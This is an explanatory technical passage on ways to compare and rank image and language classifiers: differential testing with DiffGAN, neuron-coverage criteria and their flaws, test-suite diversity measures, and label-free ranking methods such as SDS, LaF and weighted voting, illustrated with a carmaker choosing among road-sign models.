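DiffGAN balances disagreement and diversity using NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm that favours a candidate if no other is at least as good on both goals and better on one. In a one-hour test on two CIFAR-10 networks, a search for disagreement alone found 109,146 inputs on which the networks disagreed, but these inputs were very alike. A search for diversity alone found 14,538. A search for both found 80,700, with nearly as much variety as the diversity search.

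After the search, DiffGAN discards pictures that the GAN's own discriminator rejects or that look too unlike any real picture.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DiffGAN with DRfuzz, a fuzzer designed to find inputs that an old version of a model got right and a new version gets wrong. They changed DRfuzz to save every input on which the two models disagreed, and ran both tools on eight pairs of models, four for handwritten digits and four for CIFAR-10. The models in each pair differed in design, training data, training method or settings, and their accuracies were at most 3.7 percentage points apart. In runs of one, two and three hours, each repeated three times, DiffGAN found about four times as many such inputs on average. In the one-hour runs, the ratio ranged from about two to nine.

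Three people checked samples for six of the pairs. They judged 80–91% of DiffGAN's digits valid, compared with 75–82% of DRfuzz's. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 71–78% for DiffGAN and 58–67% for DRfuzz.

### Finding out which model was right

Counting the disagreements between A and B doesn't show which model is better, so someone has to label the inputs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues paid a company to label triggering inputs for the four pairs of digit classifiers. The table covers 1,000 valid inputs for each pair and tool. The second model in each pair had the higher held-out accuracy.

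| Held-out accuracy | Tool | Only first right | Only second right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.26% and 99.50% | DRfuzz | 28.2% | 48.0% | 23.8% |
| | DiffGAN | 12.1% | 74.2% | 13.7% |
| 99.09% and 99.55% | DRfuzz | 29.4% | 58.6% | 12.0% |
| | DiffGAN | 28.5% | 62.0% | 9.5% |
| 97.04% and 98.93% | DRfuzz | 26.7% | 56.0% | 17.3% |
| | DiffGAN | 19.8% | 68.7% | 11.5% |
| 98.85% and 99.33% | DRfuzz | 30.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
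| | DiffGAN | 29.8% | 59.2% | 11.0% |

The second model did better in all four pairs with both tools, so labelled disagreements ranked the models in the same order as held-out accuracy. The size of the advantage is much less reliable. In the first pair, the second model was the only correct one 1.7 times as often as the first with DRfuzz, and 6.1 times as often with DiffGAN.

Like a count of fuzzed failures, neither ratio estimates how the models would compare in use. If many of the carmaker's triggering inputs show faded signs tilted at 30 degrees, a model could do better on those and still do worse on the signs drivers usually see.

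Comparing models in pairs can also fail to produce a ranking. Each pair gets its own tests, so A could beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The number of searches grows quickly too, from three for three models to 45 for ten. Running all the models on all the triggering inputs avoids cycles, but a model that took part in more of the searches might be at a disadvantage.

The carmaker may not need to pick a single model. Aghababaeyan and colleagues trained a small program on labelled disagreements to choose which of two digit classifiers to trust for each picture. For the first pair, it chose correctly 87% of the time when trained on DiffGAN's inputs and 78% when trained on DRfuzz's. Always choosing the second model would have been correct about 74% of the time, assuming the test pictures had the same mix of outcomes as the table.

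Disagreements are much more informative when the inputs come from ordinary use. When two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only the inputs on which they disagree can affect the difference in their number of errors. On the 10,000 ordinary test digits, the first pair disagreed on just 82. Labelling those 82 would have been enough to find that the first model made 24 more errors than the second. The carmaker could likewise run A and B on a random sample of pictures from its own vehicles and pay people to label only the ones on which the models disagree.

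## What neuron coverage measures and whether it can rank models

Neuron coverage measures how much of a network's internal behaviour a test suite has exercised. Fuzzers use it to decide which inputs to keep. The carmaker could also rank A, B and C by their coverage on one suite, without labelling any inputs, but the three percentages can differ for reasons unrelated to how well the models read road signs.

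### The analogy with code coverage

In ordinary software, statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run during testing. Tests can't reveal a bug in a statement they never run, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is weaker evidence that the program works, because a statement can work on one input and fail on another.

Neuron coverage treats neurons like statements in a program, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) explains why the comparison is poor. A program skips the branches it doesn't take, but a network computes every neuron for every input, and a neuron that counts as inactive can still affect the answer. A neuron's output is also a continuous number, so reducing it to "active" or "inactive" discards most of the information. Neurons in the same layer also work together, which counting neurons individually doesn't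 capture.

Software testers also assume that inputs that run the same code tend to pass or fail together. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) points out that adversarial examples break this assumption. One of two almost identical pictures can fail while the other passes, so covering a neuron once gives little assurance about the next picture that activates it.

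### Criteria that count neurons

A *coverage criterion* is a rule for what counts as covered. The formulas below follow *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022). N is the set of neurons, T is the test suite, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n on input x.

*Neuron coverage* (NC) is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

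$$\text{NC} = \frac{|\{n : f_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Three other criteria first record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. *K-multisection coverage* (KMNC) divides that range into k equal sections, S₁ to S_k, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

$$\text{KMNC} = \frac{\sum_{n} |\{m : f_n(x) \in S_m^n \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

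*Boundary coverage* (NBC) and *strong-activation coverage* (SNAC) count neurons that leave their training range. If U is the set of neurons that some test pushes above the range, and L the set that some test pushes below it, then

$$\text{NBC} = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2 \times |N|} \qquad\qquad \text{SNAC} = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 5 on the training pictures, and four tests give 0.5, 0.7, 3.2 and 6.1. With k = 5, the tests reach two of the five sections, so k-multisection coverage for this neuron is 40%. One output is above the range and none is below it, so boundary coverage is 50% and strong-activation coverage is 100%.

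*Top-k coverage* (TKNC) compares neurons within a layer. It is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test:

$$\text{TKNC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{l} \text{top}_k(x, l)\right|}{|N|}$$

where l runs over the layers. A variant, TKNP, counts the different combinations of top-k neurons across the whole network. With k = 10, Yuan and colleagues found that 10,000 test pictures produced 10,000 combinations in a ResNet, so the variant had merely counted the pictures.

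*Surprise coverage* (SC) starts from a number a(x), the "surprise" of an input, which measures how far its neuron outputs are from those of the training data. The tester can use an estimated likelihood, a ratio of distances, or a distance that allows for correlations between neurons. The range from 0 to a chosen maximum is then divided into m equal buckets, B₁ to B_m, and coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test:

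$$\text{SC} = \frac{|\{i : a(x) \in B_i \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{m}$$

None of these formulas compares the network's answer with the correct one. A model that misreads every sign could still have 100% coverage.

### Coverage depends on the suite and the network

A coverage score depends on both the test suite and the network. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured neuron coverage for three language models on correctly classified texts from the same tasks. At a threshold of 0.75, coverage was 37% for Llama-2, 70% for T5 and 83% for BERT, the oldest and smallest of the three. The threshold mattered as much as the model, since lowering it to 0.25 raised Llama-2's coverage to 97% and BERT's to 100%.

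Coverage can differ even between two networks that give exactly the same answers. Suppose a layer has four ReLU neurons, which turn negative sums into zero, and their outputs for one picture are (4, 3, 2, 0). The tester divides each output by the largest in the layer, so that the same threshold can be used for every layer, and gets (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0). At a threshold of 0.4, the picture covers three of the four neurons.

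Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and constant (its bias) by 10, and its outgoing weights by 0.1. For any sum z,

$$0.1 \times \text{ReLU}(10z) = \text{ReLU}(z)$$

so the next layer receives the same numbers as before, and the network computes the same function on every possible picture. But the four outputs are now (40, 3, 2, 0), or (1, 0.075, 0.05, 0) after division, and the picture covers only one neuron. Coverage has fallen from 75% to 25% with no change in behaviour.

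Using raw outputs doesn't solve the problem. If the first neuron's weights shrink by a factor of 20 instead, its output drops from 4 to 0.2, below the threshold.

Rescaling a neuron doesn't change k-multisection, boundary or strong-activation coverage, because the neuron's training range scales with its outputs. Copying a neuron can change them. If three of four neurons exceed their training ranges, strong-activation coverage is 75%. Replacing the fourth neuron with four identical copies, each with a quarter of its outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but lowers coverage to three out of seven, or 43%.

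Nobody is likely to do this to win a ranking, but separately trained networks can easily differ in the scale of their neurons and in how many of those neurons do similar work. If A has 80% coverage and B has 60%, the carmaker can't tell how much of the gap comes from these differences.

### Does coverage go with robustness?

A score that depends on arbitrary details could still be useful if networks with higher coverage were more reliable. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this almost as the carmaker would. They trained 14 networks on handwritten digits and 11 on CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it on the successful attacks from each method in turn, which gave 100 networks including the originals. They measured each network's coverage with the ordinary test set for its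 task, so networks for the same task were tested on the same inputs.

They compared coverage with two measures of robustness. One was a global Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's outputs can change as its input changes. The other was the *CLEVER score*, which estimates how far an input can move before its label could change. CLEVER samples points around the input, measures how steeply the outputs change there, and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the steepest slope nearby. If the correct label leads another by 6, and the lead can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of change, no change smaller than 3 can make the other label win. A higher score means a more robust network, but the score is only an estimate and doesn't guarantee robustness. It is also slow to compute, taking 12 hours of graphics-processor time for one of the larger networks.

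Neuron coverage had a Kendall's tau between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER scores, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. If there are no ties, the network with higher neuron coverage also has the higher CLEVER score in 42% of pairs when tau is −0.16, and in about 35% when tau is −0.29. Choosing the network with higher coverage would therefore have picked the more robust one, as measured by CLEVER, less than half the time.

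Choosing the network with lower coverage would not be a sensible rule either. The correlations are weak, and 75 of the 100 networks are retrained versions of the other 25, so they provide less independent evidence than 100 unrelated networks would. Some of the study's other correlations changed with the network family. The only positive link between coverage and robustness was a weak one between strong-activation coverage and CLEVER on CIFAR-10.

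Dong and colleagues also tested whether retraining with attacks that added more coverage led to larger gains in robustness. They found no significant correlation, except a negative one for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. One explanation they offer is that retraining can produce a rather different network, whereas fixing a bug in ordinary software leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

### Does raising coverage find or fix more failures?

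Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, changed the test generator instead of comparing networks. According to Yang and colleagues, the study added a reward for neuron coverage to projected gradient descent and found that this made the attack worse at producing adversarial examples. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, report that the extra coverage could also make the inputs less natural and could coincide with finding fewer faults. Invalid images can raise coverage too, so a higher score may mean the tests are worse.

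Yang and colleagues repeated and extended a study by Yan and colleagues, using four image collections. They used DeepHunter to alter training pictures, collected the altered pictures that a network got wrong, and divided these failures into those that raised coverage and those that didn't. They then retrained networks on one group or the other. The comparison is well designed because every added picture was a failure and the groups differed only in coverage.

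The two groups of retrained networks did not differ significantly on any of the 11 measures of quality, which included the error rate under attack and the confidence of wrong answers (p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487). A larger experiment might detect a small effect of coverage, but an effect that small would not justify the extra computation.

Gradient attacks also caused significantly more failures than DeepHunter. DeepHunter still found different weaknesses, since retraining on gradient attacks made the networks worse on its tests. A likely explanation was that DeepHunter can rotate and blur pictures, which gradient attacks can't do. Yang and colleagues tested this by limiting DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, but retraining on gradient attacks still didn't fix the failures. Security testers therefore have reason to use both methods, but neither result supports ranking models by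 coverage.

### Measuring a whole layer

The best case for coverage comes from a criterion that doesn't count neurons at all. Yuan and colleagues argue that a test suite should make the neurons of a layer vary widely, both separately and together. Their *Neural Coverage* (NLC) starts from the covariance of each pair of neurons i and j:

$$c_{ij} = E\big[(f_i - E[f_i])(f_j - E[f_j])\big]$$

where E is the average over the tests. The covariance is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For i = j it is the variance, the usual measure of how far one neuron's outputs spread. NLC adds up the sizes of all these numbers for a layer, divides by the square of m_l, the number of neurons in the layer, and then sums over the layers:

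$$\text{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |c_{ij}|$$

For a layer of two neurons with variances 4 and 1 and a covariance of −1, the result is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75. There is no threshold or number of sections to choose.

To test NLC, Yuan and colleagues compared three suites for each image classifier: the ordinary test set, a suite of the same size made by adding random noise to copies of just 100 test pictures, and a suite ten times as large made in the same way. They reasoned that the real pictures were the most diverse and the smaller set of copies the least. NLC ranked the suites in that order for all six combinations of network and image collection. On a ResNet for CIFAR-10, the test set added 1.03 to the NLC of the training data, the larger set of copies 0.47 and the smaller set 0.05. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose most for the larger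 set of copies, by 4.54 percentage points compared with 2.15 for the test set, so it responded more to the number of pictures than to their variety.

NLC also worked well for guiding a fuzzer. The table shows how many of the images the fuzzer kept made a ResNet fail. Each run began with 1,000 seeds and lasted up to 10,000 rounds or six hours.

| Guide | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
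| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| K-multisection coverage | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 5 of 8 | 8 of 10 |
| Top-k coverage | 844 of 1,458 | 3,127 of 3,967 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

The comparison with random changes is not quite fair. A guided fuzzer could try up to 50 alterations in each round before keeping one, while the random fuzzer kept its first. But the random fuzzer had no limit on the size of its changes, which should have made failures easier to cause. NLC's lead over the older criteria is more convincing because all the criteria had the same number of tries and the same limits.

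A coverage metric can guide a fuzzer well and still be useless for comparing networks. The same CIFAR-10 test set raised NLC by 1.03 on the ResNet, 404 on a VGG network and 0.61 on a MobileNet, although all three were over 92% accurate. NLC is also very sensitive to rescaling, since multiplying a neuron's outputs by 10 multiplies their variance by 100.

### Objections to NLC

Adding a test to a suite can't undo the testing already done, so Kim and colleagues expect a coverage score never to fall when the suite grows. This property is called *monotonicity*, and NLC lacks it. Two tests that give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to

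$$\frac{10^2 + (-10)^2 + 5^2 + (-5)^2}{4} = 62.5$$

Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed ignoring any tests that would lower the score. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. If 10 and −10 come first, the fuzzer ignores 5 and −5, and the score stays at 100. If 5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling each test set 20 times. The gap between the highest and lowest NLC was 0.84% to 4.22% of the highest value on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. A tester comparing two suites for one network therefore can't conclude much from a difference of a few per cent.

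NLC has no maximum either, so it can't be expressed as a percentage, and a tester can't use it to decide when to stop testing. It also adds the layers' values together even though their outputs can differ greatly in size. In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

Adding up covariances loses information about how the neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give the example of two layers with three neurons each, all with a variance of 4. In the first layer, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with each of the other neurons, which have a covariance of 0 with each other. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 has a covariance of 0 with both. NLC counts each covariance twice, so both layers get the same total, 12 + 4 = 16. They suggest putting the variances and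 covariances in a matrix and taking its determinant, which reflects the volume that the outputs fill. The determinant is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. They acknowledge that the determinant would still not be monotonic.

Kim and colleagues also dispute the assumption behind Yuan and colleagues' tests that a better suite must have higher coverage. A suite of only rare, difficult cases might find many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that slightly altered pictures which don't change a network's answers make a weak suite. Kim and colleagues checked this with 101 networks containing deliberately introduced mistakes of the kind developers typically make. The altered pictures exposed 46 of the faulty networks and the original test set exposed 44. The difference is small, but it shows that the altered pictures aren't always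 the weaker suite.

These objections are stronger against NLC as a measure of how complete a test suite is than against its use in fuzzing. Kim and colleagues themselves consider the fuzzing experiment properly designed.

### Coverage in language models

Ren and colleagues tried seven criteria on transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer processes text in short pieces called tokens, and its attention modules relate the tokens to one another. The researchers treated the outputs of these modules and of the ordinary layers between them as neurons, and averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text.

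The first experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors or just to new inputs. It started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 altered copies that the model got wrong. A separate run instead added 5,000 similarly altered copies that the model still got right. In models of the type that includes Llama-2, the misclassified copies raised strong-activation coverage by 22.6 percentage points, while the correctly classified copies raised it by 21.8.

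Ren and colleagues put the average coverage advantage of the erroneous texts at 0.32% in one place and 0.28% in another, and the changes in their results table average about 0.23 percentage points. By any of these figures, nearly all of the extra coverage came from adding altered text rather than from the errors, so a suite with many failures will have about the same coverage as one with none.

Coverage was better at detecting simple differences in variety. In one check, the researchers compared the original texts with two suites made by repeatedly altering a small part of them, much as Yuan and colleagues had done with pictures. Coverage put the three suites in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations, where a configuration is a model paired with a criterion and its settings. Guessing would get about five or six right, because three suites have six possible orders. Most misses came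 with the two versions of NLC, or with low thresholds at which coverage was already close to 100%.

The other check, on the balance of categories, compared three test suites: 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between two categories. Coverage gave the expected order in 30 of 33 configurations. Part of this test was easy to pass, because the second suite differs from the first only in size, and coverage tends to rise with suite size under most criteria.

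Ren and colleagues' results on variety are more favourable to the older criteria than Yuan and colleagues' results. The two studies differ in several ways. One used text and the other used pictures, and Ren and colleagues measured total coverage, while Yuan and colleagues measured only the coverage a suite added to that of the training data. Kim and colleagues' objection to a fixed order of suites applies to both studies.

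Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer that replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words. Each method produced 10,000 new texts from 1,000 seeds.

| Guide | Adversarial texts | Gain over random (percentage points) | Extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | – | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 | 97 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 | 115 |
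| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 | 157 |
| All three | 2,045 | 4.56 | 265 |

The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but its abstract and results give 4.56%. The second figure, which applies only to the three criteria together, is correct because 2,045 minus 1,589 is 456, or 4.56% of 10,000. The combined guide found 29% more adversarial texts, which is a worthwhile gain if each text takes a lot of effort to check. If checking is easy, a tester might do as well by spending the extra time on more random changes.

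### Measuring the variety of the tests directly

If coverage mostly reflects variety, a tester can measure variety without running the candidate models. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Each begins with VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, which turns every picture into a list of numbers, or *features*, that describe its shapes and colours. The researchers rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 and put the lists in a matrix V, with one row for each picture. The *geometric diversity* of the suite S is

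$$G(S) = \det(V V^{\top})$$

The diversity score is a determinant, equal to the square of the volume spanned by the pictures' feature vectors. With two features, pictures at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. Pictures at (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) point in nearly the same direction, so their diversity is only 0.01. A duplicate picture makes the score zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The suite also can't have more pictures than features, because the determinant would again be zero.

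The other two measures are the standard deviation of the features and the *normalized compression distance*. The second uses a file compressor, which can shrink a set of similar items much more than a set of different ones.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested these measures on four image collections and five networks, using natural pictures instead of adversarial ones. They grouped similar failures and counted each group as one fault. Test suites with higher geometric diversity tended to reveal more faults. Coverage did not correlate with the number of faults or with diversity. They note that earlier studies had linked coverage to errors in suites containing adversarial examples, but not in suites of natural pictures. Natural pictures are more relevant to a carmaker interested in ordinary driving.

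Geometric diversity can't rank A, B and C, because a test suite gets the same score whichever model runs on it. For the same reason, it is a fair way to choose tests for all three. The carmaker could select a few hundred very different pictures from thousands of unlabelled road pictures, pay people to label them, and run all three models on them. However, VGG-16 learned its features from everyday objects, so its features for a 30 speed-limit sign and an 80 sign might be nearly the same. A selection made for variety also contains too many unusual pictures to estimate how often the models would fail in use.

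## Ranking models with few labels or none

A carmaker can record or generate far more road pictures than it can pay people to label. It can spend a small labelling budget on a varied set of pictures, but choosing them for variety alone ignores the models' predictions, which are very easy to collect. When models disagree about what a picture shows, at least one of them is wrong, and when nine out of ten classify a sign as a yield sign, it probably is one. Some methods use this agreement and disagreement to decide which pictures people should label, and others use it to rank the models without any labels. These methods can work well when most of the models are usually right, but they can reverse the ranking when many models make the same mistakes.

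### Choosing inputs that separate the models

The method of Meng and colleagues, sample discrimination based selection (SDS), borrows an idea from the analysis of exams. A question helps to rank students if the strong ones tend to get it right and the weak ones tend to get it wrong. SDS looks for inputs of that kind, although it starts without an answer key:

1. Run every model on every unlabelled input.
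2. Take the most common answer to each input as its provisional label.
3. Count how often each model agrees with the provisional labels, and sort the models by that count. The top 27% form one group and the bottom 27% another, a convention from exam analysis.
4. Give each input x a discrimination score:

$$D(x) = \frac{T(x) - B(x)}{n_T}$$

5. Keep the quarter of the inputs with the highest scores and draw from it at random until the budget runs out. People label these inputs, and the models' accuracy on them gives the ranking.

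Here T(x) and B(x) are the numbers of top and bottom models that agree with the provisional label, and n_T is the size of the top group. With 100 models, each group has 27. If 25 top models and 5 bottom models agree with the label, the score is 20/27, or 0.74. The random draw in step 5 limits the influence of unusual inputs with extreme scores.

The six-input example from Meng and colleagues shows why the choice of inputs matters.

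| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 4 |
| M2 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 3 |
| M3 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 2 |

Only two of the 15 possible pairs of inputs recover the full order (1 and 2, and 2 and 4), so a tester who labelled two inputs at random would recover it 13% of the time.

### How well SDS ranks models

Meng and colleagues collected 80 models from GitHub: 28 for handwritten digits, 25 for pictures of clothing and 27 for CIFAR-10. Each task had 10,000 test pictures, and the methods could use labels for between 35 and 180 of them. They repeated every experiment 50 times. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation with the true order, averaged over six label budgets.

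| Method | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDS | 0.720 | 0.731 | 0.867 |
| CES | 0.661 | 0.487 | 0.739 |
| Random choice | 0.622 | 0.421 | 0.713 |
| DeepGini, random draw from the top quarter | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.221 |
| DeepGini, highest scores | 0.416 | 0.345 | 0.177 |

On all three tasks, SDS with 60 labels did better than random choice with 180 labels. It also beat random choice and CES when there were only four models to rank, which is closer to the carmaker's situation.

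Li, Cao and colleagues introduced CES (cross-entropy-based sampling) in their work on operational testing. It picks a small sample of inputs that resembles the whole pool, so that the sample gives a good estimate of one model's accuracy. Meng and colleagues ran it once for each model and reported whichever selection gave the best ranking. This favors CES, because a tester couldn't know which selection was best without the true labels, and would have to label a separate set of inputs for each model.

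DeepGini has a different aim. According to *DeepGini* (2019), it lets testers find and label as many misclassified inputs as possible in a limited time. It scores each input by how undecided a model is:

$$\xi(x) = 1 - \sum_{i} p_i^2$$

where p_i is the probability the model gives to label i. With two labels, an even split scores 0.5 and a split of 99% to 1% scores 0.02.

Inputs with high scores are useful for debugging one model but may not help rank several. Labeling more of these inputs doesn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, random sampling from DeepGini's top quarter gave a correlation of 0.179 with 35 labels and 0.230 with 180, while random sampling from all the images improved from 0.533 to 0.819. This suggests that the models rank differently on the most uncertain images than on the whole set.

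DeepGini can also miss errors. *TestRank* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that a good classifier correctly labels most of the inputs it is unsure about and makes some of its mistakes with high confidence.

### Ranking by the vote alone

The provisional labels in SDS, chosen by majority vote, were right for 99.2% of the digits, 94.3% of the clothing images and 86.1% of the CIFAR-10 images. On clothing and CIFAR-10, the vote was more accurate than any single model.

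With labels this good, a tester could stop after step 3 and rank the models by how often they agree with the vote. Meng and colleagues tried this ranking, which needs no manual labelling, and found that, averaged over the three tasks, it was better than SDS until SDS had about 105 labels. This is probably because SDS uses the vote only to choose inputs and then ranks the models on the labelled sample alone. A tester who can label only 50 inputs would do better to use the vote in the ranking too.

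LaF, the method of Hu and colleagues, takes the vote further and uses no labels:

1. *Pruning.* Remove every input on which all the models agree, since it can't affect the order.
2. *Initial votes.* Take the majority answer as the provisional label. Each input i gets a number α_i, the share of models that disagree with this label. Each model j gets a "specialty" β_j, the share of the remaining inputs on which it agrees with the vote.
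3. *Expectation-maximization.* Use the current α and β to estimate how likely each answer is to be the true one, giving more weight to models with a high specialty. Then adjust α and β to fit those estimates better, and repeat until the fit hardly improves.
4. *Ranking.* Sort the models by their final β.

The third step assumes that model j labels input i correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i \beta_j}}$$

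Hu and colleagues call α_i the difficulty of the input, but in their formula a larger α_i means an easier input. For a model with a specialty of 0.8, raising α_i from 0.1 to 0.6 raises the chance of a correct label from 52% to 62%. *Whose Vote Should Count More*, by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, uses the same formula to combine labels from people of unknown skill. That paper defines difficulty as one divided by the number in α_i's place, so a larger number means an easier picture.

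LaF's α therefore measures easiness, and step 2 sets its starting values backwards. The later adjustments may correct this. In a simulation by Whitehill and colleagues, 50 random starting points led to almost identical accuracy. A reimplementation should still correct the starting values.

Another limitation is that Whitehill and colleagues designed the formula for questions with two possible answers. In the formula, the chance of a correct label falls towards 50% as an input gets harder. With 43 road signs to choose from, a guessing model would be right much less than half the time.

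### What LaF gets right

Hu and colleagues tested LaF with 165 models on nine datasets, including photographs, customer comments and computer programs. Only 21 of the models came with a report of their performance, so someone choosing among them would often have had little other information to judge them by.

On the original test data, LaF's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the true order for C++ programs, about as high as for Java programs. For Amazon customer comments, the correlation was 0.80, while SDS reached only 0.48 with 180 labels. LaF picked the single best model on only three of the seven original test sets.

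LaF's weakest result on these sets was 0.39, for the wildlife photographs of iWildCam. The 20 models had accuracies between 75.72% and 77.26%, so there was little difference to detect. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) reports that rankings of one classifier's accuracy on different kinds of data also became less reliable when the accuracies were close together.

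On photographs from new camera traps, the accuracies ranged more widely, from 65.30% to 76.82%, and LaF's correlation rose to 0.91. The least and most accurate models were the two wildlife classifiers whose order reversed on the new data. The model that did best on the new cameras had been almost the worst of the 20 on the original photographs. LaF ranked it first without using any labels. For the carmaker, unlabelled pictures from its own vehicles may therefore be a better guide than labelled ones from elsewhere.

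### What happens when most models are wrong

Artificially corrupted digits were a harder test. Hu and colleagues report that LaF beat the methods that use labels in nearly all of these comparisons, but some figures for those methods look wrong. For digits behind frosted glass at severity 3, random labelled samples gave an average correlation of −0.48. The models' accuracies ranged from 19% to 75%, so random samples of the same pictures should have put them in roughly the right order.

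LaF's own results don't depend on those comparisons. The table shows them for 30 digit classifiers on increasingly blurred pictures.

| Severity of blur | Accuracy of the models | LaF's correlation with the true order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59–96% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 32–85% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 10–43% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4–20% | −0.07 |
| 5 | 2–18% | 0.03 |

LaF's ranking became useless once every model was wrong on more than half of the pictures. It can also fail when one of the models is fairly good. For the strongest elastic distortion, which bends the digits, accuracies ranged from 12% to 71% and LaF's correlation was −0.45.

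The six-input example shows how a majority vote can pick the wrong label. Suppose the task has only two labels, such as "stop sign" and "no stop sign", so any two wrong models give the same answer. On input 2, M2 and M3 are wrong and outvote M1, which is right. On input 5, all three models are wrong and agree with each other, so all three are counted as correct.

| Model | Correct answers | Answers that agree with the vote |
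|---|---|---|
| M1 | 4 | 4 |
| M2 | 3 | 5 |
| M3 | 2 | 4 |

The vote ranks M2 first and ties M1, the best model, with M3, the worst. LaF would drop input 5, but M2 would still have the highest initial specialty and so the most weight in the next round. Input 2 is also the input that both successful pairs share. The inputs that best reveal a superior model are sometimes those that only it gets right, and a vote is likely to be wrong on them.

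Near-copies of a model make the problem worse. Suppose a buyer is comparing three wildlife classifiers: the 76.82% model, the 65.30% model, and a renamed copy of the 65.30% model. The two copies always form the majority, so they agree with the majority vote 100% of the time. The better model must disagree with them on at least 11.52% of the photographs, because its accuracy is that much higher. It therefore scores at most 88.48% and comes last. Whitehill and colleagues state the assumption that fails here, that labellers make mistakes independently of one another once the true label is fixed.

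SDS is partly protected because people label the inputs it selects. In this example, the photographs with the highest discrimination scores would be those on which the better model disagrees with the copies, and the human labels would show that the better model is right more often.

### Models that share their mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

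*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) most clearly measures what this does to a ranking. It tested 13 "agents", each a language model with its own prompt or set-up, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. Six agents used the same weak model, Llama 3.2, and scored 43–49%. Four used versions of a stronger model, Qwen 2.5, and scored 76–83%.

Berti-Equille ranked the agents with the Dawid–Skene method, which, like LaF, alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating how reliable each source is. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.62 with the true order because it put the six weak agents first. But on simulated agents with independent errors, the method worked better than a plain vote.

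The remedy is to make a group of related agents count as roughly one vote. Agent a gets the weight

$$w_a = \frac{1}{1 + m_a}$$

where m_a is the number of other agents that give the same answer as a on at least a set share of the questions, such as half. The six Llama agents then have a weight of one sixth each. The rule needs no information about where a model came from. With these weights, the correlation rose to 0.94. On a larger set of 10,000 questions it was 0.68, but the methods without such weights still had negative correlations.

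Giving related models less weight is a mistake when they agree because they are right. Berti-Equille formed many smaller groups from the 13 agents and compared the weighted vote with a plain vote on MMLU. The weighted vote was more accurate in 98% of the randomly drawn groups whose largest family of agents was not the most accurate, but less accurate in 84% of those whose largest family was. Two statistics that need no labels were little better than guessing at telling these cases apart.

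A few labels were enough to beat a weighted vote that used none. Choosing the agent that did best on 20 labelled MMLU questions gave 80.5% accuracy on the rest, compared with 71.1% for the vote.

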